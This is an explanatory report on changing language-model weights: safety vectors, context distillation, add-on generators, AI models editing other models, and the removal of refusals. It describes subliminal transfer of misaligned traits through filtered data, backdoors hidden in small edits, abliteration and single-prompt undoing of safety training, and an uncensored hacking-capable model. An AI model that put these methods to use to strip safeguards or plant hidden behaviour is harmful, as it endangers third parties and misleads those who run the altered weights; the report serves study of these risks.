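Adding a weight difference can make a model less safe, even when the difference comes from the same model family. Models fine-tuned for a speciality often start to answer harmful requests that they used to refuse. *ENCHTABLE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) aims to repair such models without the data used for fine-tuning, by adding a "safety vector", a weight difference taken from a well-aligned model of the same architecture. The fine-tuned models gave unsafe answers to 80.2% of test queries after training on code, 47.1%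 after maths and 8.3% after medicine. An earlier method based on plain task arithmetic cut the first two figures to 2.0% and 4.2% but raised the medical one to 23.3%.

Wu and colleagues trained their own safety vector on a linearised version of the model, in which the approximation above holds exactly, and scaled it to limit conflicts with the speciality. The medical model then had an unsafe rate of 0.2% and scored 0.738 on medical questions, compared with 4.8% and 0.569 for the best earlier method. The repair needs both the original pre-trained model and the aligned one, which is not a problem with open-weight families.

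Moving a change between unrelated models takes some training. *Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes PorTAL, a 2026 system that learns a task once in a form not tied to any one model, then fits a thin translation layer for each new model. PorTAL recovered about 98% of the improvement from training a LoRA from scratch on the new model. The models had only 1.7 to 8 billion weights, and every new task still needs its own training run.

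### Training a model to answer without its prompt

People who want a behaviour but have no fine-tuned model to copy it from can often get it with a prompt. Context distillation makes the effect of the prompt permanent. The original model, with the prompt c in front of every input, acts as the teacher. A copy of it that never sees c is the student, and training adjusts the student's weights θ′ until it answers as the teacher does:

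minimise over θ′: the average over x of KL( p_θ(y | c, x) ‖ p_θ′(y | x) )

Here x is an ordinary input, y is an answer, and θ stands for the teacher's weights, which stay fixed. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) )

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose c is an instruction to greet people in French. At the start of a reply, the teacher gives "Bonjour" a probability of 0.8 and "Hello" 0.2, while the student gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is 0.8 ln 8 + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36. After training moves the student's probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the divergence is about 0.03.

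The modifier needs the prompt c, unlabelled inputs x, which a language model can write, and enough compute to train the student. Nobody has to supply correct answers, because the teacher produces the targets. The student can't be expected to learn anything that c doesn't bring out in the teacher.

The choice of inputs matters a great deal when c is a document. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) distilled 100 short passages into Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. When they trained the model on the same question they later asked, it scored 98.8% of what it scored with the passage in its prompt. That is an upper limit, since a modifier rarely knows the questions in advance. When they trained on 20 questions per passage written by another model, the figure was 50.6%. With 100 questions it was 65.0%, but training took more than ten minutes per passage. A tone or a standing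 instruction affects almost every answer, so general prompts probably cover it better than they cover a page of separate facts.

A related approach trains the model on text it wrote itself, without matching probabilities. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model read a passage, write notes on what follows from it, and fine-tune on those notes. They used reinforcement learning to reward the notes that helped most. Without the passage in the prompt, the model's accuracy on questions rose from 33.5% to 47.0%, slightly higher than with notes written by GPT-4.1. The rewards depend on questions with known answers, so this method needs labelled data, unlike context distillation.

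### Networks that generate the add-on

Context distillation has to start afresh for every prompt. A weight-generating network, or hypernetwork, does most of the work in advance. Its input is a document or a description, and its output is a LoRA add-on for a particular base model. Doc-to-LoRA, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, trains such a generator H with the same objective as before, except that training now adjusts the generator's weights φ and averages over many documents c:

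minimise over φ: the average over c and x of KL( p_θ(y | c, x) ‖ p_θ+H(c)(y | x) )

The base model never changes during this training. The base model reads a new document, and the generator takes the internal vectors from every layer. It condenses each layer's vectors, however many there are, into eight. It then computes one row of A and one column of B from each of the eight, which gives a rank-8 add-on for the second MLP matrix, the one that ROME edits. The generator handles a long document in chunks and stacks the results, so the rank grows with the document's length.

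On a standard reading test, Gemma 2 2B with such an add-on scored 82.5% of what it scored with the passage in its prompt, and the generator took less than a second. On two of three tests with long documents, the figure was only about half. With Mistral 7B as the base model, none of the methods that store a long document in the weights did much better than giving the model no document. Charakorn and colleagues also tested the model on questions unrelated to the text it had absorbed. After absorbing a book chapter, it scored 0.126, compared with 0.175 for the unmodified model with the same chapter in its prompt. Ordinary context distillation caused no such loss. The training data contained only questions about the document provided, and Charakorn and colleagues suspect that the generator learned to produce add-ons suited only to such questions.

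*Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026) starts from a description of a small text task, such as flagging urgent messages. One model restates the description with a few examples, and a second, trained for the paper, produces the add-on in 2.33 seconds. The add-on mixes 64 shared sets of matrices for each type of layer, so the second model only has to choose the proportions. The restated description goes into the prompt, so only part of the result is a change to the model.

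With this combination, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights got 73.8% of answers exactly right on tasks that were not in the generator's training data. With a prompt alone, the same model got 9.8% and a model with 32 billion weights got 68.7%. GPT-5.2 wrote both the training tasks and the test tasks, so the generator's score may be inflated. On 1,618 descriptions from real users, the small model nearly matched the one about fifty times its size, scoring 50.7% against 51.9%.

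In *Drag-and-Drop LLMs*, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2025) built a generator that takes up to 128 unlabelled prompts from a new dataset and produces an add-on in under a second. To train it, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on several datasets and saved the resulting add-ons. The generator then learned to produce an add-on's weights, rather than answers, from a batch of prompts in the dataset used to train that add-on.

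The largest reported gains are measured against the average add-on trained on another dataset, and many of those add-ons had made the model worse. Compared with the unmodified model, the generated add-ons raised accuracy on five of seven tests of common-sense reasoning. The biggest jump, from 16.6% to 87.9%, was on questions with two options. Guessing would score 50% on these, so the model may have gained much of that accuracy by learning to answer in the expected form. On MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy fell from 29.3% to 23.9%. The method also needs varied training data, since a generator trained on only two datasets brought almost no gain.

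Until recently, generators had been built only for fairly small models. Devine and colleagues, from the company Interval, built one for DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights. They trained most of the generator on five models with 1 to 3 billion weights, then fitted new input and output layers to the large one. With an add-on as its only source, the model predicted 84.9% of the next tokens in documents of up to 4,096 tokens, compared with 63.4% for the unmodified model reading the same text. At 8,192 tokens, twice the length of the longest training document, the advantage almost disappeared. At 16,384, the model did much worse with the add-on than without it. So far, they have tested only how well the model reproduces a document, not whether it can answer questions about one.

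The seconds that these systems take per add-on leave out the cost of training the generator:

| System | Input | Largest base model | Training of the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drag-and-Drop LLMs (Liang and colleagues) | up to 128 prompts | 7 billion weights | a library of fine-tuned add-ons, then 5,000 steps |
| Doc-to-LoRA (Charakorn and colleagues) | a document | 7 billion | 3.2 million texts, 100,000 steps on 8 GPUs |
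| Program-as-Weights (Zhang and colleagues) | a description | 0.8 billion | 10 million examples, about 72 hours on 3 GPUs |
| Internalizer (Devine and colleagues) | a document | 284 billion | five small models first, then about 3 days on 64 GPUs |

If a generator takes C GPU-hours to train and its users make N add-ons, each add-on's share of the training is C/N GPU-hours, on top of the few seconds needed to produce it. Training Program-as-Weights took about 216 GPU-hours, or 78 GPU-seconds per add-on if people make 10,000 of them. This excludes the compute GPT-5.2 used to write 10 million examples. The last stage of Internalizer alone took roughly 4,600 GPU-hours. Ordinary fine-tuning needs much less compute for a single change, but only one person has to train a generator before others can use it. Zhang and colleagues offer a public demonstration of theirs, so a user who can describe a task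 needs neither training data nor any knowledge of training.

Users can also combine several documents into a single add-on with *Latent Merger* (2026), which merges the compact codes that a generator forms for the documents and decodes the merged code.

### Training on another model's outputs

Developers often make a cheaper model by distillation, which means training a student model on the outputs of a more capable teacher. The student learns what those outputs show, even if the two models have quite different designs. If both started from the same model, the student may also learn something that no reader would find in the outputs.

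Alex Cloud and colleagues published the main evidence for this in *Nature* in April 2026 and called the effect subliminal learning. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), they prompted GPT-4.1 to have a favourite animal or tree, such as the owl, and had it produce only numbers. They then trained a student model on those numbers. When asked, the student named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite, so training on numbers alone does not explain the result. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

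In a further experiment, the teacher was misaligned, meaning it tended to give harmful answers. The researchers removed every number with negative associations from its output, but the student still produced harmful answers, so filtering the data for content is evidently not enough. The transfer occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model, and the researchers say the mechanism is still unclear.

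A short calculation makes the need for a shared starting model less mysterious. Suppose the student has the weights θ₀ and the teacher θ₀ + τ, where τ is small. By the approximation used for task arithmetic, their outputs on any input differ by about Jτ. One gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by

Δ = η JᵀJτ

where η is the step size. To see whether this leads towards the teacher, take the inner product with τ:

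τᵀΔ = η ‖Jτ‖² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, whatever the input is about. Imitating the teacher on numbers therefore moves the student in the teacher's general direction, which includes the preference for owls. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so its step need not align with τ, just as the difference (1, 0) had no useful meaning for the network with swapped units. The calculation covers only a first small step and doesn't show how much of the preference transfers. It also assumes that the teacher's weights were changed, but it applies to a prompted teacher if some small weight change would have had the same effect as the prompt. In that case, subliminal learning is essentially context distillation with inputs unrelated to the prompt.

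The effect is less reliable on open-weight models. Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10,000 number sequences per dataset and trained the students with LoRA at various ranks. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and the preferences for eagles, owls and wolves transferred best at rank 64. The preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. In general, the effect was weak at very low and very high ranks and absent with full fine-tuning. It also appeared in Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. That may be right for open models, but Cloud and colleagues got their most reliable results from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how the service trains, so it is unclear whether the conclusion applies to those models.

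The system prompt made an even bigger difference. Before training, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Nief and colleagues trained it at rank 32, with Qwen's standard system prompt, on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves. It then mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with that prompt, but in only 12.9% without it. In another run, at rank 8, they trained the model with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers when tested with the same prompt, and in 0.9% when tested with Qwen's standard one.

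The model's name in the system prompt seems to trigger the learned behaviour. Applying the add-on only at the tokens for "Qwen" reproduced most of the effect for cats and eagles, while applying it at all other tokens produced very little. Someone who tests such a model with a different system prompt from the one used in training could easily miss what it has learned.

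## AI models that edit the weights of other models

The networks that turn a document into an add-on can do only that job, and must first be trained for it. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that a general-purpose language model can change another network's weights without being trained to do so. They call this weight-space programming. The language model, or editor, receives a network's weights and a goal in plain words. It works out what parts of the network compute, or ought to compute, and sets new values for some of the weights. It is not allowed to compute gradients or write a training loop.

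OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited the weights in these experiments. *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* (Honnibal, 2026) includes a table showing that the help it had varied a good deal. Astra worked from the raw numbers only on networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. One of these was a controller that had never got a simulated car over an obstacle. Astra saw the weights and a recording of one failure, and changed 3.5% of the weights in a single reply. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reports that the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. With language models, Astra could also write and run Python code, and for edits it could run the model too.

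### The repair of a looping model

The best-known result concerns Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open-weight model with about 800 million weights. It often repeats the same few lines of reasoning until it reaches its length limit, a fault its documentation warns about. Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to improve the model at mathematics and supplied practice problems. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the prompt mentioned looping as a possible problem but not how to fix it. Astra could use up to 50 forward passes, each of which could cover a whole batch of problems.

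*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reconstructs the repair from the logs that the MIT team released. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. One text in each pair contained productive reasoning, and the other contained the same reasoning stuck in a loop. Astra ran the model on all eight texts and recorded the residual stream at one layer. The loop direction u is the average vector for the looping texts minus the average for the productive ones, scaled to length 1. It is an activation direction, made in much the same way as one for a formal tone.

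Astra then looked for the weights that write u into the stream. The second matrix of an MLP layer, the one that ROME edits, produces a weighted sum of its columns, h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …, where the activations h₁, h₂, … depend on the input. The inner product u·wⱼ is the amount by which column j pushes the stream towards looping. Astra changed the columns by the rule

wⱼ → wⱼ − α(u·wⱼ)u

If a column has a component of 2 along u, then α = 1 reduces it to 0 and α = 6 turns it into −10, so the column now pushes away from looping. Nothing in the column changes except its component along u. Astra chose α and the columns by trial and error, testing each version on a new batch of practice problems:

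| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| none | about 9% |
| all columns, α = 1 | 33% |
| all columns, α = 2 | 43% |
| all columns, α = 3 | 48% |
| random direction instead of u | 12.5% |
| 64 columns per layer, α = 6 | 55% |

In each of the two layers, the final version changed the 64 columns that wrote the most u on looping text. Each column has 1,024 entries, so the edit changed 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. Astra found u in 15 minutes, then spent about eight hours on α and the columns.

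Accuracy rose from 7.9% to 48.1% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and from 13.8% to 67.1% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The model also got better at following instructions, with its IFEval score rising from 21.0% to 62.3%, although Astra had worked only on mathematics. The share of MATH-500 answers that ran into the length limit fell from 93% to 33%, which accounts for the improvement. The model could already solve many of these problems but had rarely reached an answer.

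A control experiment supports this reading. Gemma 3 270M, a small model from Google, is also poor at mathematics but rarely loops. With the same tools, Astra raised its accuracy from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

The repair works. Barry measured 50.9% on MATH-500 with Astra's edit, and *Edits Without Abilities* cites replications in which other frontier models found the same kind of fix. Anyone can run the original and edited models in a browser with TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground*. It is less clear how reliably an editor finds such a repair. Takehi and colleagues ran Astra once for each budget of passes, and more passes did not always help. With 25 passes, the edited model scored only 14.1% on MATH-500 and 39.9% on IFEval, below the 49.0% it scored on IFEval with 10 passes.

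The size of the gain also depends on sampling settings, the rules by which software picks each next word from the model's probabilities. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which the gain shrinks sharply under other settings. Some operators could therefore have avoided part of the problem by changing these settings, without editing the weights.

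### Sixteen examples of a new task

The Qwen repair drew on thousands of practice problems. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas gave their editors sixteen examples. The six tasks were to give a word's antonym, name a country's capital, put a verb in the past tense, translate into French, double a number, and add seven to a number. The edited model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, averaged 89.3% with examples in its prompt but almost always failed without them. The editors had to make it succeed without examples in the prompt. They could run it at most fifty times, with up to 64 inputs per run, and could not use gradients.

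| Method | Finished runs | Accuracy, finished runs | Accuracy, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 16 of 18 | 88.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14 of 18 | 90.4% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 16 of 18 | 93.0% | 87.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 18 of 18 | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| LoRA | 18 of 18 | 87.9% | 87.9% |

The last column scores unfinished runs as the editor left them, which puts Opus 5.5 behind LoRA. Fable's average goes up because its two unfinished runs left good edits in place. Gemini needed a limit of 150 turns to do this well. It finished one run in six with the 80 turns the others had.

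The editors also had an advantage over LoRA because they knew the tasks. In about half of the runs, the editor added word pairs from its own knowledge, and these sometimes covered most of the hidden test. When Skianis and Likas restricted the editors to the sixteen examples, editing was roughly as accurate as fine-tuning but no better, with Gemini scoring 85.8% and Astra 81.0%, compared with 86.5% to 88.2% for methods that use gradients.

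Most editors measured how the sixteen examples shift the residual stream at the end of the prompt, then wrote that shift, v, into the weights. In the neatest version, they overwrote a nearly inactive MLP unit, giving it a key k that detects the test's prompt format and a value of v. This model's MLP layers multiply two copies of the match between the key and the input x, so the unit adds roughly (k·x)²v to the stream. A match of 1 adds all of v, while a match of 0.1 adds about 1% of it, so the edit barely affects ordinary text. Fable's edits typically changed about 8,500 of the model's 494 million weights.

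Because the key detects a particular format, the edit fails when the format changes. When Skianis and Likas phrased the same task as a question and answer, accuracy with Fable's edits fell to 13%, compared with 89% for the unedited model with examples in its prompt and 48% after a small gradient-based update. When Astra was told that the test would use four wordings, and could see them, its average accuracy over the four rose from 32% to 78%. However, its accuracy on the original wording fell from 93% to 84%, and it was only 20.9% on five other wordings.

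The editors hardly needed the answers to the sixteen examples. Given only a sentence describing the task and the sixteen inputs, Gemini finished 14 of 18 runs and averaged 94% on unseen items in those runs, or 83% across all 18. It supplied the answers itself, which works for French vocabulary or capital cities because it knows them, but would not work for a company's internal product codes. In another version, Gemini saw all the test inputs without answers. In tasks with no general rule, it memorised an answer for each input and scored between 0% and 17% on other items.

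Results on larger models were mixed. On a model with 7 billion weights, the six finished edits averaged 89.7%, compared with 73.0% for LoRA. On a model with 14 billion weights, an edit for counting the letters in a word scored 16%, compared with 98% for putting examples in the prompt.

### Installing an ability the network lacked

Takehi and colleagues concluded from the Gemma control that an edit can remove an obstacle but cannot add a missing ability. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested that limit in *WeightCode*. Their editor, Claude Opus 5.5, writes a program that reads a network's weights and computes how to change them. The editor may submit up to eight versions for scoring.

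One network translates commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. Its training data included "jump" only as a command by itself, and it failed every longer command that contained the word. Given the grammar of the command language, Opus wrote a program that moved the network's internal vector for "jump" to the average of those for "walk", "look" and "run", and added an output for the new action. After this change to 257 weights, the network got 99.8% of the longer commands right. In a second case, an agent that moves around a simulated room had learned to go to objects but never picked them up. Opus used eight demonstrations to write an edit that raised the agent's success at picking up objects from 0% to 98.4%. Ordinary training on the same demonstrations reached at most 1.1% when the agent also had to keep its old skill.

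These abilities are new by any ordinary standard, but the edits connect them to something the network could already do. Before the edits, the first network could repeat and combine actions, and the agent could find an object. Neither case shows that an editor could add a body of chemical knowledge to a model that has never learned any chemistry. The networks were also small. The largest, an image classifier, had 11.7 million weights.

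The program can be reused on other networks. Li and colleagues ran ten of their programs on five more image networks, trained separately from the original, and the programs kept between 83% and 110% of the original gain on average. Copying the weight changes themselves to these networks gave almost no gain, as expected, because the networks' hidden units differ. One person with a good editor could therefore write a program that others run on their own networks, using their own examples and no language model.

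### Writing a network from nothing

Takehi and colleagues also had Astra write whole networks, starting from weights of zero. This doesn't modify a trained model, but it bears on how well an editor understands the weights it writes. In their most striking example, Astra received the rules and source code of a miniature version of the arcade game Breakout and wrote a network of 20,486 weights. The network scored 517 points, while one they trained for 500 million steps scored 25. This comparison probably overstates how well Astra did relative to training, since a well-tuned training run in an earlier study reached 679, though possibly under different scoring.

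Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the experiment three times and got scores of 514, 550 and 307. To check that Astra was not recalling a network it had already seen, they created two variants of the game, one mirrored and one upside down. Astra's new networks averaged 515 on both, while the network for the standard game scored almost nothing on either.

Maier objected that Astra had designed a program (work out where the ball will land, then move the paddle there) and translated it into weights. He said the MIT team should have compared the network with the same strategy in ordinary code. Goworek and colleagues made that comparison, and their results support him. Astra's networks scored only half to two-thirds as much as its Python programs. Its Breakout network had only 815 nonzero weights. Two AI models, working from the weights without running the network, turned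 it back into Python code that chose the same move in all 49,189 game positions tested. A trained network is much harder to convert back into code this way because nearly all its weights are in use.

The method worked less well on a task that has no simple program. Without showing Astra any images, Goworek and colleagues asked it for a network that recognises handwritten digits. Its three attempts averaged about 50% accuracy. A very simple method that does need the data, comparing each image with the average picture of each digit, gets 82%, and a trained network of the same size gets 97%.

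### Why other agents failed to repair language models

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, set AI agents 42 tasks on networks of 2,000 to 7 billion weights, and concluded that agents cannot yet patch language models. These are the average scores of the two best agents, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Kind of task | Tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 10 | 0.744 | 0.928 |
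| Repairing networks | 13 | 0.404 | 0.571 (9 tasks) |
| Recognising impossible edits | 5 | 0.492 | 0.260 |
| Writing networks from zero | 6 | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Compressing without data | 8 | 0.207 | 0.220 |

Four of the repair tasks involve reasoning loops, the fault that Astra fixed in Qwen. Opus scored above zero on three of them and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on one. The two weakest agents scored zero on all four, and GPT-6.1 Sol did not attempt them.

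Differences in testing explain much of the conflict with the MIT result. Astra found its repair by trying one version after another on practice problems. WeightBench is designed to prevent this kind of search. Agents can't load the usual software for running a model, and they get only the measurements that each task allows. If they multiply weights and inputs in a way that amounts to a forward pass, monitoring software flags the run. A flagged run scores zero until a person reviews it, and nobody had reviewed any yet, so all the scores are lower bounds.

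The scoring is also stricter. Each task score is

S = G · e^(−2.23D) · (1 − 0.1s) · (1 − 0.1c)

where G is the improvement as a share of the greatest possible improvement, D is the loss on unrelated tests, and s and c are the shares of the editing and computing budgets that the agent used. A loss of ten points on unrelated tests cuts the score by a fifth. If the greatest possible score on MATH-500 is taken as 100%, Astra's repair has G = (48.1 − 7.9)/(100 − 7.9), or about 0.44, before any deductions. A success that made headlines would thus look mediocre in this table. Marasini and colleagues also did not test Astra, and gave each agent only one or two attempts per task.

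Both teams' results can therefore be right. A frontier model can repair some faults in a small language model when it can test its edits freely, but it mostly fails when testing is restricted. The MIT conditions are more realistic for judging who could modify a model, because no one limits how many times a person who has downloaded the weights can run it.

### What the editor understands

Takehi and colleagues describe Astra's ability to read and write weights as "well past what we'd expect from humans or conventional algorithms". That claim is true only if Astra understands weights produced by training and can do something with them that established methods could not.

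The evidence on reading trained weights is mixed. Astra identified the game that every network played, both in the MIT experiments and in the replication by Goworek and colleagues. But Goedecke (2026) pointed out in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that the first layer of these networks connects directly to squares on the board, and that the prompt labelled what each input stood for. A person can see much the same thing in a heatmap made with three lines of Python. Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three games of their own design, and Astra recovered where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked.

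Some apparent reading of weights also comes from familiarity with the dataset. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Claude Opus 5.5 examined a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes. It correctly found that the outputs fall into two groups, vehicles and animals. When the researcher shuffled the order of the classes, Opus still found the groups, but it misidentified every pair of classes it tried to interpret because it had relied on remembering the usual order.

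The largest body of evidence comes from Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani's benchmark. Nearly all of Astra's failures in it involved weights learned from data, and none involved weights that a program had constructed. One task was to merge pairs of similar dog and cat breeds in a classifier's final layer. Astra averaged the two breeds' weights in all ten cases and failed every one. Any photograph shows only one of the two breeds, so averaging lowers the merged class's score and a different class can win. Taking the larger of each pair of weights works in eight of the ten cases. After a hint that the layer's inputs are never negative, Astra found this rule itself and also passed eight.

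Astra could do the mathematics needed to solve the problem but had not checked how the trained network behaves. Astra 6.2 did much better, which suggests that this is changing quickly, although part of the gap arises because the comparison used cases where the older model had done badly.

A stronger objection is that Astra did nothing new to Qwen. Goedecke argues that a competent researcher would have followed the known method of comparing looping and non-looping text, finding the weights responsible and reducing them. Wang and colleagues show that the edit is mathematically a form of activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to a model's activations as it runs. The change to each matrix is a column times a row, uvᵀ, so at each token it adds the direction u to the residual stream with a strength, v·h, that depends on the current activations h.

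Barry showed that much of the work needs no language model. Astra's eight-hour search amounted to finding a v that pushes looping tokens away from u and barely affects productive ones. Both conditions are linear in v, so standard optimisation software can find the v that meets them with the smallest sum of absolute values of its entries. Each solution took about a minute. With Astra's direction, the result scored 51.7% on MATH-500 and changed an eighth as many weights. When Barry instead computed a direction from the model's own output with a simple repetition detector, the result scored 47.8%. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (Yao, 2026) reports a similar finding on WeightBench's loop tasks, where a fixed set of formulas scored 0.373 and Opus 5.5 scored 0.284.

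Astra deserves credit for choosing the approach. Barry took the two layers from Astra's edit and knew from the start what kind of fix to look for. Wang and colleagues found that a direction built from short invented texts, like Astra's, works substantially better than one built from Qwen's real output, but the difference was small in Barry's test.

Goedecke also thinks ordinary training is still the best way to update a model. The results on the digit networks support this where data is plentiful, and so does the poor performance of edits when the wording changes. It is less clear with only a handful of examples, since edits matched fine-tuning on the six word tasks and beat it in Li and colleagues' experiments.

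On balance, the critics are right that the editor applies known methods and that its understanding of trained weights is patchy. This matters a great deal for claims about AI improving itself, but less for who could modify a model, because a person who doesn't know the methods can now ask the editor to apply them.

### What a modifier still needs

The skill required to edit a model has fallen the most. Takehi and colleagues' AI editor chose the method, wrote the code and ran the tests. In Skianis and Likas's experiments, an edit by Astra cost about one dollar and took 4 to 27 turns. Edits by the other models cost four to seven dollars.

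Developers of commercial editors can refuse a job, and a provider's filters interrupted two of Skianis and Likas's runs. Open-weight editors don't have this restriction but are much weaker, although better tools can make up part of the difference. Yao gave two of them a library that computes the weight changes once the editor has planned the edit. On 15 tasks from another benchmark, OpenWSP, the average score of Kimi K3.1 rose from 10.3 to 65.7, and that of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 0.4 to 39.6. General-purpose mathematical tools helped much less, raising the scores only to 29.9 and 0.7.

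Editing a model also requires less data than it used to, though the reduction depends on the edit. A sentence and some sample inputs are enough if the editor can already produce the correct answers. A repair like Qwen's requires problems for testing each version, and adding a new ability requires a rule or demonstrations that describe it. None of this has to come from the original training data.

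An inexperienced modifier may also not know what to check after an edit. One of Gemini's edits taught Qwen2.5-0.5B to add seven without mistakes, but it raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, from 17 to more than 750,000. A person who tested only the sums would have missed this damage. The compact units that carry a task can also carry a backdoor, which such a person would be even less likely to notice.

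Using an AI model to edit another model still requires write access to the edited model's weights. In all of these experiments, the researchers had those weights and gave them to the editor or loaded them into its Python session. A GPT-6 Astra subscriber can have it edit a downloaded copy of Qwen but not its own weights, because only OpenAI and those it trusts with the weights can change them.

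## Lost refusals and hidden behaviour after small changes

A small change to a model's weights can do harm in two ways. The person running the model may want the change, usually because the original refused some of their requests, and any harm then falls on someone else. Or they may not know about the change and rely on answers that the modifier has tampered with. The methods overlap a good deal, but someone who removes refusals can advertise it, while someone who plants a false fact or a backdoor has to hide it and also get other people to run the altered weights.

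### Why refusals are easy to remove

Developers train chat models to decline certain requests, such as requests for help breaking into computers. This training affects which requests a model answers much more than what it knows, so a model that declines to write an attack program often still has the ability to write one. Uncensored models have been available on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, since at least 2023, according to *What does abliteration actually cost*. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a chat model's refusals depended largely on a single direction in its internal activations. This finding led to a way of removing refusals that its users call abliteration, which takes fewer resources than extensive fine-tuning.

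Microsoft researchers reported in February 2026 that training on a single prompt, with no example answer, reliably undid the safety training of all 15 open-weight language models they tested. The models came from six developers and had 7 to 20 billion weights. The prompt was fairly mild and contained nothing about violence, illegal activity or explicit content, but training on it made OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B more likely to comply in every category of SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that models ought to refuse. The approach also worked on an image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1, with ten prompts from one category.

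ROME also needed only one example to change a single fact, but here one prompt changed the model's behaviour on many subjects. The sixteen-example edits to Qwen failed as soon as the prompt was reworded. A likely reason for the difference is that the Qwen edits had to create a new link between a kind of input and a particular output, while refusal is something the model already applies across subjects. If refusals about weapons, fraud and hate speech all depend on much the same internal signal, as the 2024 finding suggests, then training that weakens the signal for one subject will weaken it for the rest. Microsoft's result fits this explanation but doesn't test it.

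In each round of training, the model wrote several answers to the prompt, a second model scored them, and the software adjusted the first model's weights according to the scores. The scores took the place of the missing example answers, so most of the information about what to change came from the second model. To repeat this, a modifier would need write access to the weights, enough computing to train one model while running another, and the skill to set up the training. Microsoft's announcement is good evidence that removal needs hardly any data, but it gives no hardware, running time or cost, so it doesn't show that removal is cheap.

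Refusals can also disappear by accident, as they did in the specialised models that Wu and colleagues tried to repair. Microsoft therefore advises teams to test safety as well as capability whenever they adapt a model. It also says that current safety training reduces harmful output in many real deployments, which is compatible with its results because most users never retrain a model.

### How many there are, and the case of GLM-5.3

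In July, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). This agrees with Casper and colleagues' estimate of thousands. But uploaders choose the tags themselves, and the count doesn't show how well refusals were removed or how many people use the models. Many of these models are probably too weak to help with anything very dangerous.

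That is not true of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai). The company had trained it specifically to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August Zhipu announced that it would delay publishing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. During the delay, only selected security partners had access. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that modified versions were online within days of the release.

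One of them was a commercial product, a version of GLM-5.3. SUN MEDIA's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型*, published on 3 September 2026, reports that a start-up had launched it that Monday. The company says it removed the refusals but kept the model's ability to reason, write programs and act as an agent. It offers the model for offensive security work, testing AI agents and red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before somebody else does. The product seems to be aimed at developers annoyed by the caution of mainstream models such as Anthropic's Fable 5. It still doesn't produce text about self-harm or sexual material involving children.

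Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, found it alarming that an American company could sell dangerous capabilities without oversight. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, feared a grey market in which companies shop for unrestricted models.

Researchers at Anthropic then tested how dangerous GLM-5.3 was. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public five months earlier because of its hacking ability. Both models had to build exploits, programs that use a flaw to make other software do what an attacker wants. For known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, Vonk reports 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos. On 100 tasks that required full control of an open-source program, GLM-5.3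 succeeded in 4% and Mythos in 6%. Claude Opus 4.6 and the previous model in the GLM series, GLM-5.2, scored zero.

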